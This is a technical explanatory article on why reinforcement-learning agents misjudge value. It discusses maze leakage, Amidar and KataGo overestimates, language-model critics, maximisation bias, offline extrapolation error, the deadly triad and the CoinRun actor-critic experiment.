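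A result by Yann Ollivier helps to explain this. If the agent makes each transition as often as its reverse, temporal-difference learning minimises the sum of the error in the differences in value between successive states, weighted by γ, and the error in the values themselves, weighted by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, the error in the values themselves gets 1% of the weight. If the estimates for a whole room are too high by the same amount, the differences between them are still right, so they add very little to the total.

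To test whether the coordinates caused the leak, Penedones and colleagues manually transformed them so that the two sides of each wall lay far apart. Temporal-difference training then produced value estimates that jumped sharply at the walls and had a much smaller error. The leak had begun because the original coordinates placed points on opposite sides of a wall close together, even though the path between them was long.

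*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) reports the same fault in a harder setting. The agents had to learn from recorded data how to reach any goal g in a maze, so the value function V(s,g) had to cover every pair of position and goal. An agent that used an ordinary multilayer network and was trained with GCIVL, a temporal-difference method, assigned high values to places that were near the goal in a straight line but on the wrong side of a wall. QRL, which has a different learning objective, produced values that followed the real path to the goal.

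QRL also used a different architecture, called IQE, whose output always behaves like a travel distance. The direct route is never longer than a detour through a third place, though the way there may be longer than the way back. Kang and colleagues therefore swapped the two architectures. GCIVL with IQE leaked much less than before, while QRL with the ordinary network failed to learn usable values. They conclude that the architecture, not the learning objective, had prevented the leak.

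This conclusion is reasonable for the leak itself, but it rests mainly on the GCIVL comparison, because when a network learns nothing usable, we can't tell whether its objective would have stopped a leak. The objective does affect performance. In mazes, GCIVL with IQE reached more goals than GCIVL with the ordinary network, but fewer than QRL with IQE. In tasks where a robot arm handles objects, IQE tended to make GCIVL worse and QRL almost never succeeded, so an architecture that suits distances in a maze may not suit other kinds of task.

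### An Atari player that stands still

Leakage gives a state the value of a neighbour it resembles. In other cases the network's estimate for a new state is high even though the network doesn't treat that state as similar to anything familiar. Witty, Lee and colleagues studied such a case in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), with an agent for the Atari game Amidar. The player moves along a grid of lines, earns reward the first time it covers each line segment, and loses if it touches one of five enemies.

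The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning. It received the current and three previous frames in greyscale and used what were then the standard improvements to the method. Training took about 50 million actions, always from the same starting position and with enemies that moved on a fixed timetable. Witty and colleagues rebuilt the game so that they could change single elements of it, and then compared three groups of states:

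- **On-policy states** are those the trained agent reaches when it follows its own policy.
- **Off-policy states** are those it could reach but normally doesn't. To produce them, the researchers let the agent take 10 or 20 random actions in mid-game, or let it take over games that a human or another agent had begun.
- **Unreachable states** cannot occur in the original game. The researchers removed one to four enemies, shifted one enemy along its path, added a line segment, marked one to four segments as already covered, or started the player somewhere else.

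For each condition, they recorded the total reward and the value estimate error, which is the network's estimate V(s) minus the return the agent then obtained. In the ordinary game, the errors were small and were positive about as often as negative. In off-policy and unreachable states, the network always overestimated the return.

In one example, marking a single segment as covered cut the agent's reward by a factor of about ten, even though it brought the agent closer to finishing the level. Covered segments and new starting positions hurt performance most overall. The agent mostly stood still, and it often lost without covering a single segment. Agents trained on the changed games from the beginning earned 77% of the normal reward with covered segments and 90% with random starting positions, so these changes did not make the game much harder. When enemies were missing, even an agent trained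 for that condition earned only 14%, so low scores there are harder to interpret.

Witty and colleagues also compared activity in the network's last layer between test and training states. In the conditions where the agent did worst, this activity was furthest from any seen in training. In *Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms*, slides on the same experiments, Littman, one of the researchers, describes the agent as having learned a path instead of principles. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* argues that deep agents tend to memorise because their early value targets have little structure.

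Agents whose training stopped after 10 to 40 million actions earned less in the ordinary game than those trained for longer, but slightly more in changed games. Smaller networks also did somewhat better in changed games, especially when Witty and colleagues halved the fully connected layers. Starting each training game with 50 random actions helped most. An agent trained this way earned almost twice as much as the original agent in unreachable states and in games that humans had begun, and it did better in every condition.

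### Does the overestimate cause the inaction?

Across the conditions, higher value error was very strongly associated with lower reward. Witty and colleagues take this as evidence that the agent's choice of actions is related to how well it estimates value. Littman reports a similar association in CoinRun.

But the error would rise as the return fell even if the value estimate had no influence on the agent's actions. Suppose the network outputs 10 in every state, because 10 was about right in training. If the agent obtains returns of 10, 6 and 2 in three conditions, the errors are 0, 4 and 8. The error is always 10 minus the return, so the two are perfectly negatively correlated even though the estimate never changed. Anything that lowers the return will produce this pattern, including a harder game or a fault in the policy.

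The chart of the results adds to the problem by dividing each error by the total reward in the same condition, which gives 0, 0.67 and 4 in the example. Even an error of 1 in all three conditions would become 0.1, 0.17 and 0.5, so errors would appear to rise as rewards fell.

A DQN agent picks the action with the highest Q estimate, so adding 8 to every estimate in a state leaves the action unchanged. An agent that stands still when it could earn reward must therefore have its actions in the wrong order, and since the DQN had no separate policy, that order must have come from its value network. The overestimates of V(s) don't show that the order was wrong, because they could have been just as large if it had been right. A direct test would make the agent take each available action in the same state and compare the returns with the Q estimates.

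The consistent overestimation may come from the network's training, which was mostly on states along a path that earned reward and included few states worth almost nothing. If the network's output for an unfamiliar screen stays near the values it learned in training, it will overestimate whenever the agent then does badly. Q-learning also biases estimates upward, because its targets take the maximum over uncertain estimates.

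### KataGo's confidence in lost games

KataGo, an open-source program that plays the board game Go, estimates its own chance of winning, so researchers can follow a value estimate through a whole game in unfamiliar positions. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. Human amateurs could beat these opponents, but one opponent won more than 95% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was playing well above the level of the best humans.

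In the games it lost, KataGo typically predicted a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game. The prediction often collapsed only one move before the decisive loss. In one game on the accompanying site, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the estimate fell from 91% at move 248 to below 1% at move 250. It then recovered to 99% or higher twice, at moves 254 and 268, but was below 1% again at moves 266 and 272. The loss came at move 273. The opponent's estimates changed much more slowly.

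A prediction of victory can be wrong because a good position is misjudged or because the player later makes a mistake. A later mistake is unlikely to explain a wrong prediction made one move before a decisive loss, so these games are better evidence of a faulty value estimate than the averages from Amidar. They also suggest how such an estimate could affect play. If every available move has an estimated winning chance above 99%, the estimates differ by less than one percentage point and give the program little basis for choosing the move that would save it.

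KataGo chooses moves by combining its network with a search through possible continuations. With more search, it evaluated the decisive positions more accurately and lost less often, but it still lost 72% of 50 games when it examined 10 million continuations per move. The search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches, so it can correct an error only when it looks far enough ahead to get past the positions the network misjudges.

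Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network by comparing pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, with only one of each pair being of the problematic type. Activity differed clearly in a few channels of one late layer, with no comparable difference in earlier layers. KataGo's developers had meanwhile begun to start 0.08% of its training games from such positions, which changed the same channels. The retrained program almost always beat the original opponent. After more training, however, the opponent won 47% of their games with a variation of the same approach.

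Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, KataGo and an opponent took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The resulting program lost only a few percent of its games to the opponents it had trained against. A new opponent, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, then beat it 81% of the time. The variations of the attack looked only slightly different to human players, but the network's learned representations didn't seem to generalise smoothly from one to the next.

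Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, and the same class of attack still worked. Changing the architecture had reduced the leak in the mazes, so the two cases probably have different causes. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program learns only from games against an opponent with the same strength and blind spots. Bootstrapping is also unlikely to be the main cause, because KataGo learns to predict winners mainly from the results of finished games.

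### Critics for language models

When a language model solves a mathematics problem, the value of a half-written solution is the probability that the model will reach the right answer. Many developers now train such models without a critic, the network that estimates this value, because accurate critics are hard to obtain. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured how accurate critics are, including on problems unlike those in training.

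They compared two kinds of critic. A one-shot critic outputs a number directly, and a reasoning critic first writes out an assessment of the partial solution. Both learned to predict the success of the same fixed model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, from the results of completed solutions. To obtain reference values, the researchers let the model finish each partial solution several times and took the average result. The table gives the mean squared error on four sets of problems:

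| Problems | Distance from training | One-shot critic | Reasoning critic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR (mathematics) | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| Math500 (easier mathematics) | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
| AIME24 (harder mathematics) | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science questions) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

A squared error of 0.067 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. The one-shot critic's error was almost twice as high on Math500 as in training, but it was lower than in training on the two more distant sets. Most partial solutions to hard problems probably have a success rate near 0, so even a critic that always gives a low number will be nearly right. The lower error therefore doesn't show that the critic understands science questions better than its training problems. Comparing the two critics on the same problems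 makes more sense, and in that comparison reasoning helped on all four sets, with a larger benefit on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones.

Squared error doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so we can't tell from these figures whether language-model critics overestimate in unfamiliar situations as the Amidar network did. The figures do show that a larger network doesn't reliably reduce the error. One-shot critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters had very similar errors, and the results varied sharply between random seeds. The reasoning critics, however, improved steadily with size.

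A critic also needs information about the model it is judging. One model may correctly complete a partial solution that another would get wrong, so skill at mathematics isn't enough to predict the outcome. Without training for the task, OpenAI's GPT-5 had an error of 0.129 on the researchers' benchmark, even when the prompt described the model and its average success rate. The trained 8-billion-parameter reasoning critic had an error of 0.051.

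Shan and colleagues also measured whether the critics ranked actions correctly, which the Amidar study had left open. They generated several possible next passages for a solution and checked how often the critic gave its highest score to the one with the highest actual success rate. With two candidates, the one-shot critic was right 60% of the time and the reasoning critic 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. With eight candidates, the figures were 20% and 33%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

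The better critic modestly improved the trained model. After reinforcement learning with the reasoning critic, the model answered an average of 51.9% of problems correctly across six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% with a one-shot critic and 50.2% with GRPO, a common method that uses no critic. Each round of training with the reasoning critic required about 2.1 times as much computation as a round of standard PPO.

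## Why are untried actions valued too highly?

When a Q-network estimates the values of many actions that the agent has never taken, such as the jump in the corridor, some estimates will be too high and others too low. But the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and the Q-learning target also contains the highest estimate, so the estimates that are too high have far more influence than those that are too low.

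### How a maximum turns random errors into a bias

Suppose a state has three actions, each truly worth 0. Each estimate has an independent error that is equally likely to lie anywhere between −1 and 1, so no single estimate is biased. The highest estimate is below 0 only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight, and on average it is 0.5. An agent that uses the highest estimate as the state's value therefore overvalues the state by 0.5 on average.

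When n actions are equally good and the errors in their estimated values lie between −ε and ε, the highest estimate is on average too high by ε(n − 1)/(n + 1), and the Q-learning target is too high by γ times that amount. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) derived this result in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* and argued that the bias was a main reason Q-learning often failed when combined with neural networks.

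Bootstrapping then builds the bias into other estimates. Suppose every state has three such actions, and fresh errors of the same size enter each time the agent computes a target. If the estimates are already too high by b, the next targets are too high by γ(b + 0.5). The bias stops growing when b = γ(b + 0.5), which gives

b = 0.5γ / (1 − γ)

This is 4.5 for γ = 0.9 and 0.99 × 0.5 / 0.01 = 49.5 for γ = 0.99, even though the environment contains no reward.

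This model is highly simplified. The figure of 0.5 requires all three actions to have the same true value. If one action is so much better that the ranges of error don't overlap, the maximum is always that action's estimate and there is no bias. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to be near its upper limit in navigation, where many movements lead to places of about equal value, and near 0 in games where only a few moves are good. A real network's errors also persist from one update to the next, whereas the model draws new ones each time. Because the actions share parameters, their errors partly rise and fall together. An error common to all three actions shifts the maximum by the same amount and averages out to 0, so it adds no bias. The figure of 49.5 therefore illustrates how a bias can accumulate, but a real agent's bias could be much smaller.

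But even a small bias can lead the agent to choose the wrong action far from a goal, where the true values of neighbouring states are nearly equal. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 at the goal, the values of states 59 and 60 steps from the goal differ by only 0.0055. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that with five actions and a goal 60 steps away, the errors must stay below about 0.0094 for Q-learning to find the best route, whatever the value of γ. Their calculation assumes a worst case, in which only the estimate at the start of the route is biased.

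They also tested six kinds of approximator on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The best, which interpolated between stored examples, failed completely once γ reached 0.98. With one of the neural networks, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no return in this task could exceed 1.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) reports that overestimation in Atari games was more common and more severe than researchers had acknowledged. The paper's method, Double DQN, chooses the action for the target with one network and takes its value from another. If the two networks' errors were independent, the second network's value would be unbiased even when the first had chosen the action by overestimating it. In the example with three worthless actions, the average estimate would be 0 instead of 0.5.

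However, the second network in Double DQN is an older copy of the first, so it shares many of the same errors. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, attribute Double DQN's remaining overestimation to these shared errors. When they explicitly trained two value functions, overestimation fell further and the agent scored higher than Double DQN in 47 of 57 Atari games.

### Past the edge of the data

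So far we have treated the errors as equally large for every action. But a network's errors are usually larger for actions unlike those in its training data, and they follow a pattern that depends on how the network generalises.

Suppose an action is a number a between 0 and 1, such as how hard to press a pedal, and its true value is a − a². The best action is 0.5, which is worth 0.25. The data contain only the actions 0, 0.2 and 0.4, and the agent fits a straight line to their values. The least-squares line is 0.6a + 0.013:

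| Action a | In the data | True value | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | Yes | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | Yes | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | No | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| 1 | No | 0.00 | 0.61 |

The line is off by at most 0.03 at the recorded actions, so checking it against the data would reveal little. But the greedy agent picks a = 1, where the line predicts 0.61 and the true value is 0. Repeating the best recorded action would have earned it 0.24.

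Whether more data helps depends on where the observations lie. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses linear regression to illustrate how estimates approach the truth as the number of observations grows. But a line fitted to a million actions spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 would still have a slope of 0.6 and would predict 0.63 at a = 1.

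If the recorded actions were 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the line would slope down and be too high at a = 0 instead. The agent would then pick a = 0, which is also worth nothing. The agent searches the whole range for the highest value, so it picks whichever end the line rises towards.

Bootstrapping spreads the error to the recorded actions. Suppose every action leads back to the same state and γ = 0.9. The target for each of the three recorded actions then includes 0.9 times the estimate for a = 1. The estimates settle at 6.13 for a = 1 and 5.77 for a = 0.4. The highest return any policy can obtain is 2.5, and the agent obtains 0 because it always picks a = 1. It greatly overvalues a = 0.4 even though its data contain the correct reward for that action.

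*Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a vicious cycle. An inflated estimate for an untried action raises the targets for recorded actions, and when the network fits those higher targets, its estimates for untried actions can rise again. In the example, the estimates converge because γ is below 1 and the line raises the untried action's estimate by only as much as the targets rose. With other approximators, each increase can be larger than the last.

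### Three datasets for a hopping robot

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) named extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* and listed three related causes. The data may contain nothing similar to the action in question. If the environment involves chance, the few recorded outcomes of an action may be unrepresentative. Even with enough data, training gives most weight to the state-action pairs most common in the dataset, so the network may be a poor fit for the pairs that the agent's current policy would choose.

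To find out how much this matters in practice, they trained agents on recorded data from Hopper, a simulated robot with one leg. The agents used Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient (DDPG), an actor-critic method for actions that vary continuously. Its critic learns Q(s,a) by bootstrapping, and its actor learns to output whatever action the critic values most. The actor therefore plays the part of the maximum in Q-learning. Each agent learned from one of three datasets and never acted in the environment except for evaluation:

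- **Final buffer.** Another DDPG agent trained for 1 million steps with a lot of random noise added to its actions, and the researchers stored everything it experienced. The noise was meant to make the data cover a wide range of states and actions.
- **Concurrent.** Two DDPG agents trained side by side for 1 million steps. Only one of them acted, with less noise than in the final buffer, and both learned from its experience.
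- **Imitation.** A fully trained DDPG agent acted as an expert and recorded 1 million steps.

In all three cases, the agents that learned from recorded data did much worse than the agents that had collected it. With the final buffer, the value estimates were highly unstable despite the variety of the data. In the concurrent experiment, the agent that didn't act did far worse than the agent that acted in every trial, even though both used the same algorithm and data. Its value estimates diverged, while those of the acting agent remained stable.

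The failure was especially clear with the expert data, where simply copying the recorded actions should have worked fairly well. Instead, the agent quickly moved to actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn the task. Expert data contain many good actions but hardly any bad ones, so nothing in the data could lower the critic's estimates for bad actions, as with the straight line at a = 1.

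Extrapolation error can also affect an agent that acts in the environment, although new experience then corrects the error. In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) added learned features of the state and action to the value function's input. A simulated four-legged robot trained this way improved over time, but its reward had large temporary drops that coincided with jumps in the estimated values. The researchers suspect that the larger input made the network more prone to extrapolation error on unfamiliar actions.

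### Twins with the same data

The Hopper experiments don't show whether bootstrapping caused the failures or only made them worse, because DDPG always bootstraps. To separate the possible causes, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the concurrent experiment to pairs of Double DQN agents on Atari games. In each pair, only the active agent played the game. The active and passive agents started with different weights but learned from the same batches of data in the same order.

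Across 57 games, the passive agents generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for their active twins. The active and passive networks gave similar values to the actions that the active agent usually took, but agreed less about the others. After 100 million steps, they disagreed about the best action in more than 75% of states on average. The passive network strongly overestimated some of its values in only about 12 games, so large overestimation can't explain most of the failures.

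Ostrovski and colleagues then trained the passive agent on the same sequence of targets as the active agent. They ran this and later tests mostly on four representative games. The passive network no longer overestimated values compared with the active one, but its performance improved only a little, and it still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but doesn't cause it.

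A stricter version of the experiment began with a single trained agent. The researchers copied it, then trained the copy on data from the original, which kept playing but was no longer trained. Although the copy started with the same good policy that produced the data, its performance collapsed quickly in all but the easiest games.

The collapse was just as bad when the copy learned without the maximum in its targets. In one test it used SARSA, a temporal-difference method whose target contains the value of the action the playing agent took next. In another it used Monte Carlo regression, which doesn't bootstrap. In both tests the copy learned accurate values for the usual actions, but its estimates for rare actions had large errors and were sometimes too high. The copy still took the action with the highest estimate when it played, so one overvalued action at a critical moment can lose a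 game.

Other changes to the experiment suggest that the data and the network both contribute to the passive agent's poor performance. When the active agent took more random actions during training, its data covered more of the alternatives, and the passive agent came closer to the active agent's performance. Adding randomness to the game itself, by sometimes repeating the previous action, had no substantial effect. A larger store of past experience mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. Training the passive network more often on the same data made its performance worse, which rules out insufficient training as the explanation.

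Wider networks reduced the gap between the twins in simple control tasks, while deeper ones tended to increase it. The gap also shrank as the passive agent shared more layers with the active one. When it shared all but the last layer, it performed as well as the active agent. This fits the idea that the passive network generalises wrongly from common to rare actions, though sharing layers also limits differences that arise for other reasons.

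The passive agent did much better when 10% to 20% of its data came from its own play, and the gap between it and its twin disappeared at 50%. Its own play includes the actions it wrongly values most, which its twin's data are likely to lack.

The value estimates were unstable or diverged on all three Hopper datasets, but rose far too high in only about a fifth of the Atari games. One likely reason is that an Atari agent chooses from at most 18 actions, whereas the DDPG actor in Hopper can search a continuous range for the point where the critic overestimates value the most.

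### The highest values lie at the edge

A more recent measurement shows where such a search ends up. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) describes value functions trained on four datasets of simulated robot movements. They learned only from recorded state-action pairs, by SARSA, so the targets contained no maximum over untried actions. The researchers then trained a policy to find the action with the highest estimated value in each state. The table gives the average size of the actions as a percentage of the largest size allowed:

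| Dataset | Highest-valued actions | Highest-valued actions with layer normalisation | Recorded actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (medium) | 95% | 94% | 62% |
| Pen (cloned) | 99% | 99% | 84% |
| AntMaze (U-maze, diverse) | 99% | 99% | 81% |
| AntMaze (ultra, diverse) | 98% | 98% | 81% |

The highest-valued actions were almost always at the limit of what the robot could do, well beyond the typical recorded action, as we would expect from straight-line extrapolation. The networks consisted of ReLU units, which output 0 for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Such networks tend towards linear functions far from their training data, so if the estimated value is rising where the data end, it keeps rising up to the limit. A robot's action also has several dimensions, one for each motor, and an upward trend in just one can be enough to make the agent select an unintended action.

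Layer normalisation rescales the activity within each layer of the network to a standard size, which puts an upper bound on the estimated values. Many researchers use it to stop estimates from growing out of control. In this test it barely changed which actions had the highest values, because a function with an upper bound can still rise right up to the edge of the range of possible actions.

The measurement shows that taking the maximum systematically favours actions for which there is little evidence in the data. It doesn't include the returns that these actions would earn, and a large action isn't necessarily a bad one.

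### Estimates that feed on themselves

Value estimates can grow without limit when an agent combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, in which states or actions occur in different proportions than they would under the policy being evaluated. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, call this combination the deadly triad. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) explains it with a two-state example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy.

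State 1 leads to state 2, and no step ever earns a reward, so both states are worth 0. The value function has a single parameter w, with V(1) = w and V(2) = 2w. The correct answer is w = 0, but suppose that w starts at 1, with γ = 0.9. A temporal-difference update in state 1 has a target of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, which is higher than the current estimate of 1, so w rises. This raises V(2) by twice as much as V(1), and the next target is higher still. In general, an update in state 1 changes w by

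Δw = η(2γ − 1)w

so w moves away from 0 whenever γ is above 0.5. With η = 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates it is about 2,200.

Removing any one of the three conditions prevents this. If the values were stored in a table, an update in state 1 would not change V(2), so the target would stay fixed. With Monte Carlo regression, the target would be the observed return of 0. If the agent trained on states as often as it visited them, updates in state 2 would keep w from growing. For example, if state 2 usually leads back to itself, each update there reduces w by about 4%, so an agent that stays for many steps more than cancels the 8% increase from a single update in state 1.

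Offline learning makes the third condition hard to avoid, because the data don't change when the policy does. In *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) describe how the same loop arises between actions. If an untried action is valued too highly, bootstrapping raises the values of recorded actions. Because neural networks are smooth functions, this can raise the untried action's value too, which raises the next target. Gulcehre and colleagues prove that the estimates can then grow without bound.

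Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games to find out how often this happens in deep networks. They combined different training targets, network sizes and ways of sampling past experience into 336 settings and ran each setting three times per game. The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. They used the term "soft divergence" for estimates that went beyond this limit.

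No estimate grew without bound in any run, but soft divergence was common, occurring in 61% of the runs with ordinary Q-learning. Estimates frequently grew to more than a million and then typically fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern in the two-state example by adding a second parameter, which let the values rise sharply at first and then settle at the correct answer of 0.

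The rate of soft divergence depended on all three conditions, though not always as the researchers had expected:

- **Bootstrapping.** Ordinary Q-learning exceeded the limit in 94% of runs when it bootstrapped after one step, but in 21% when it first added up ten steps of real rewards.
- **Off-policy data.** The rate for ordinary Q-learning rose from 52% to 77% when training concentrated more heavily on transitions with large errors, which moves the data further from what the agent normally experiences.
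- **Function approximation.** The researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like tables and diverge less. Instead, the rate for ordinary Q-learning rose from 53% with small networks to 67% with larger ones.

Taking the maximum also contributed. Some runs used one network to choose the action in the target and took that action's value from another, the network in training. This reduced only the bias from the maximum, and the rate fell from 61% to 33%. When the value came from the older copy instead, as in Double DQN, the rate was about 10%.

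The returns an agent can realistically obtain are usually far below the limit of 100, so runs that stayed under it may still have overestimated greatly. Unlike the offline Hopper agents, all of these agents also kept playing, so they had new experience to correct their estimates.

### Which errors change the choice

Runs with soft divergence tended to score worse, but some agents with estimates of around 1,000 still played reasonably well. Van Hasselt and colleagues infer that these agents ranked the actions roughly correctly. Errors mislead an agent only if they change this ranking, so, as with the Amidar agent, an equal error for every action in a state does not affect its choice.

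In the straight-line example, bootstrapping added 5.52 to the estimate for each action when every action led back to the same state. Subtracting 5.52 from each estimate would correct most of the overestimation, but the agent would still pick a = 1 because the slope of the line would be unchanged. Similarly, when Ostrovski and colleagues gave the passive agent its twin's targets, the overestimation disappeared but the agent still failed.

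Fakoor and colleagues point out two more cases in which an overestimate is harmless. An untried action's inflated value can still be well below the value of a good, familiar action, so the overestimate does not make the agent switch. And in an actor-critic agent, an inflated value has no effect if the actor never finds the action.

Underestimates can also mislead the agent if they affect the best action more than the others. In offline learning, the agent then only misses the best action, whereas an overestimate can lead it to an untried one.

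An error that is equal for all actions in one state can still change the agent's choice in the previous state. Suppose the agent can go to state X, which has three actions worth 0, or to state Y, which has one action worth 0.3. The estimates again have independent errors between −1 and 1. The bias does no harm within X, since all its actions are equally good. But X appears to be worth 0.5 on average and Y 0.3, so an agent that learns from these averages goes to X and earns nothing.

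## Is the policy or the value function at fault?

An inflated value estimate misleads an agent only if it affects the agent's actions. Some agents use the value function to choose every action, while others do not use it after training.

### Which network chooses the action

An agent trained by Q-learning takes the action with the highest estimated value, so it has no policy apart from its value function. If it keeps taking an action that earns nothing when a better one is available, its value estimates must rank the actions wrongly.

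In an actor-critic agent such as PPO, the actor chooses the actions, and how much the critic's errors matter depends on how the agent computes advantages during training. PPO usually adds up the temporal-difference errors of the current step and later ones:

Â(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, only the first temporal-difference error counts, so if V(s′) is too high by e, the estimated advantage of stepping to s′ is too high by γe. With a larger λ, the second temporal-difference error partly cancels this excess because it subtracts the same V(s′). The remaining excess is γ(1 − λ)e, which is about 5% of e for γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95. With λ = 1, the value estimates of all later states cancel, and the advantage is the observed return minus V(s). Since V(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes in s, a mistake in V(s) makes training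 noisier but favours no action on average.

Little of the error cancels if the critic overvalues a whole region. Suppose it overestimates the value of every state from s′ onwards by e, and the agent stays in those states for a long time. With the same settings, the estimated advantage of entering the region is then too high by 0.98e. An overestimate that has spread across an entire room could therefore lead a PPO actor to learn to enter the room, while an isolated overestimate would have little effect.

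Agents that plan, such as KataGo, consult the value function at every decision, usually together with a policy that suggests which actions to examine.

GRPO, which Shan and colleagues describe, trains language models without a critic (a learned value function), so of the two, only the policy can generalise wrongly. If developers use a learned model to give the reward, that model can also be wrong, but this is a fault in the reward. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The advantage of each answer is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others has −0.58. Every part of an answer receives the same advantage, so a useless habit that occurs in a correct answer becomes more probable along with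 the steps that solved the problem.

### The coin and the wall

An actor-critic agent has two networks that can generalise differently, and Langosco and colleagues examined both in an experiment on CoinRun, a Procgen game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which ended the episode. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agent learned by PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels. Its actor and critic were separate networks on top of a shared convolutional network that processed the image.

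In the test levels the coin was in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This behaviour fits at least two proxies, "go right" and "go to the wall at the end".

To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues recorded its output for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The average value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also calculated which parts of the image most influenced the value. The end wall mattered at least as much as the coin, though this method couldn't rule out that the coin had some effect.

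The critic's high value at the end of the level is a clearer error than its failure to value a coin in the middle. A value function is supposed to predict the return of the agent's own policy, and this policy tends to run past a coin in the middle of a level, so ignoring that coin is less wrong than it seems. But an agent that has reached the end of a level and finds no coin there earns nothing unless it turns back.

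To separate the two proxies, Langosco and colleagues next made the end wall permeable, so that the agent could walk through it. Every time the agent reached the wall (n = 114), it walked through and kept going right, whereas an agent that followed the critic's values would have stopped at the wall or returned to it. The actor had learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall.

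### Why training never corrected the disagreement

The most likely reason is that the coin ended the episode, so the agent never got past the wall during training. Up to the wall, the two proxies imply the same action. Each step to the right brings the agent closer to the wall and raises the critic's value, so the advantages favour going right. The proxies imply different actions only beyond the wall, where neither network was trained.

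Further training with permeable walls would probably have exposed the difference. Suppose the critic's value were 9 at the wall and 5 behind it. The temporal-difference error for walking through would be 0.999 × 5 − 9, or about −4, and the resulting update would make the agent less likely to go right there. But the agent was no longer learning during the test, so the drop in value did not affect its actions.

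The experiment shows that the actor wasn't following the critic at test time. Both networks had generalised wrongly, but only the actor's error determined where the agent went. Correcting the critic after training would not have stopped the agent from running past the coin. If the agent had chosen its actions by the critic's values instead, it would have gone to the wall and probably still missed the coin.

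The critic may still have influenced the actor during training, but probably not by valuing the wall instead of the coin. The two were always together in the training levels, so a critic that valued only the coin would have given the same estimates there, leading to the same advantages and the same updates to the actor. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the true value function.

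The critic could still have affected the actor through their shared convolutional network, because training the critic also changes the features the actor receives. Repeating the experiment with separate networks would have shown how much this mattered, but Langosco and colleagues didn't do this.

### Good values that the policy doesn't use

Researchers in offline reinforcement learning have usually blamed errors in the value function, and the divergent estimates of the Hopper agents show why. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested whether this explanation still holds for more recent methods. They chose methods that first train a value function and then train a policy from it, a step known as policy extraction. This let them change each step separately.

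They used three ways of learning values, one of which was SARSA. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) approximates the value of the best action while using only recorded actions. Contrastive RL, for tasks with a specified goal, learns how likely each action is to lead to that goal. They combined these with three ways of extracting a policy:

- Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions and gives each one a weight of exp(αA), so actions with a higher advantage count for more.
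- DDPG+BC moves the policy towards actions with a higher Q, but penalises it for straying from the recorded actions.
- SfBC samples several actions from a policy that imitates the data and takes the one with the highest Q. It therefore consults the value function at every decision, as a planning agent does.

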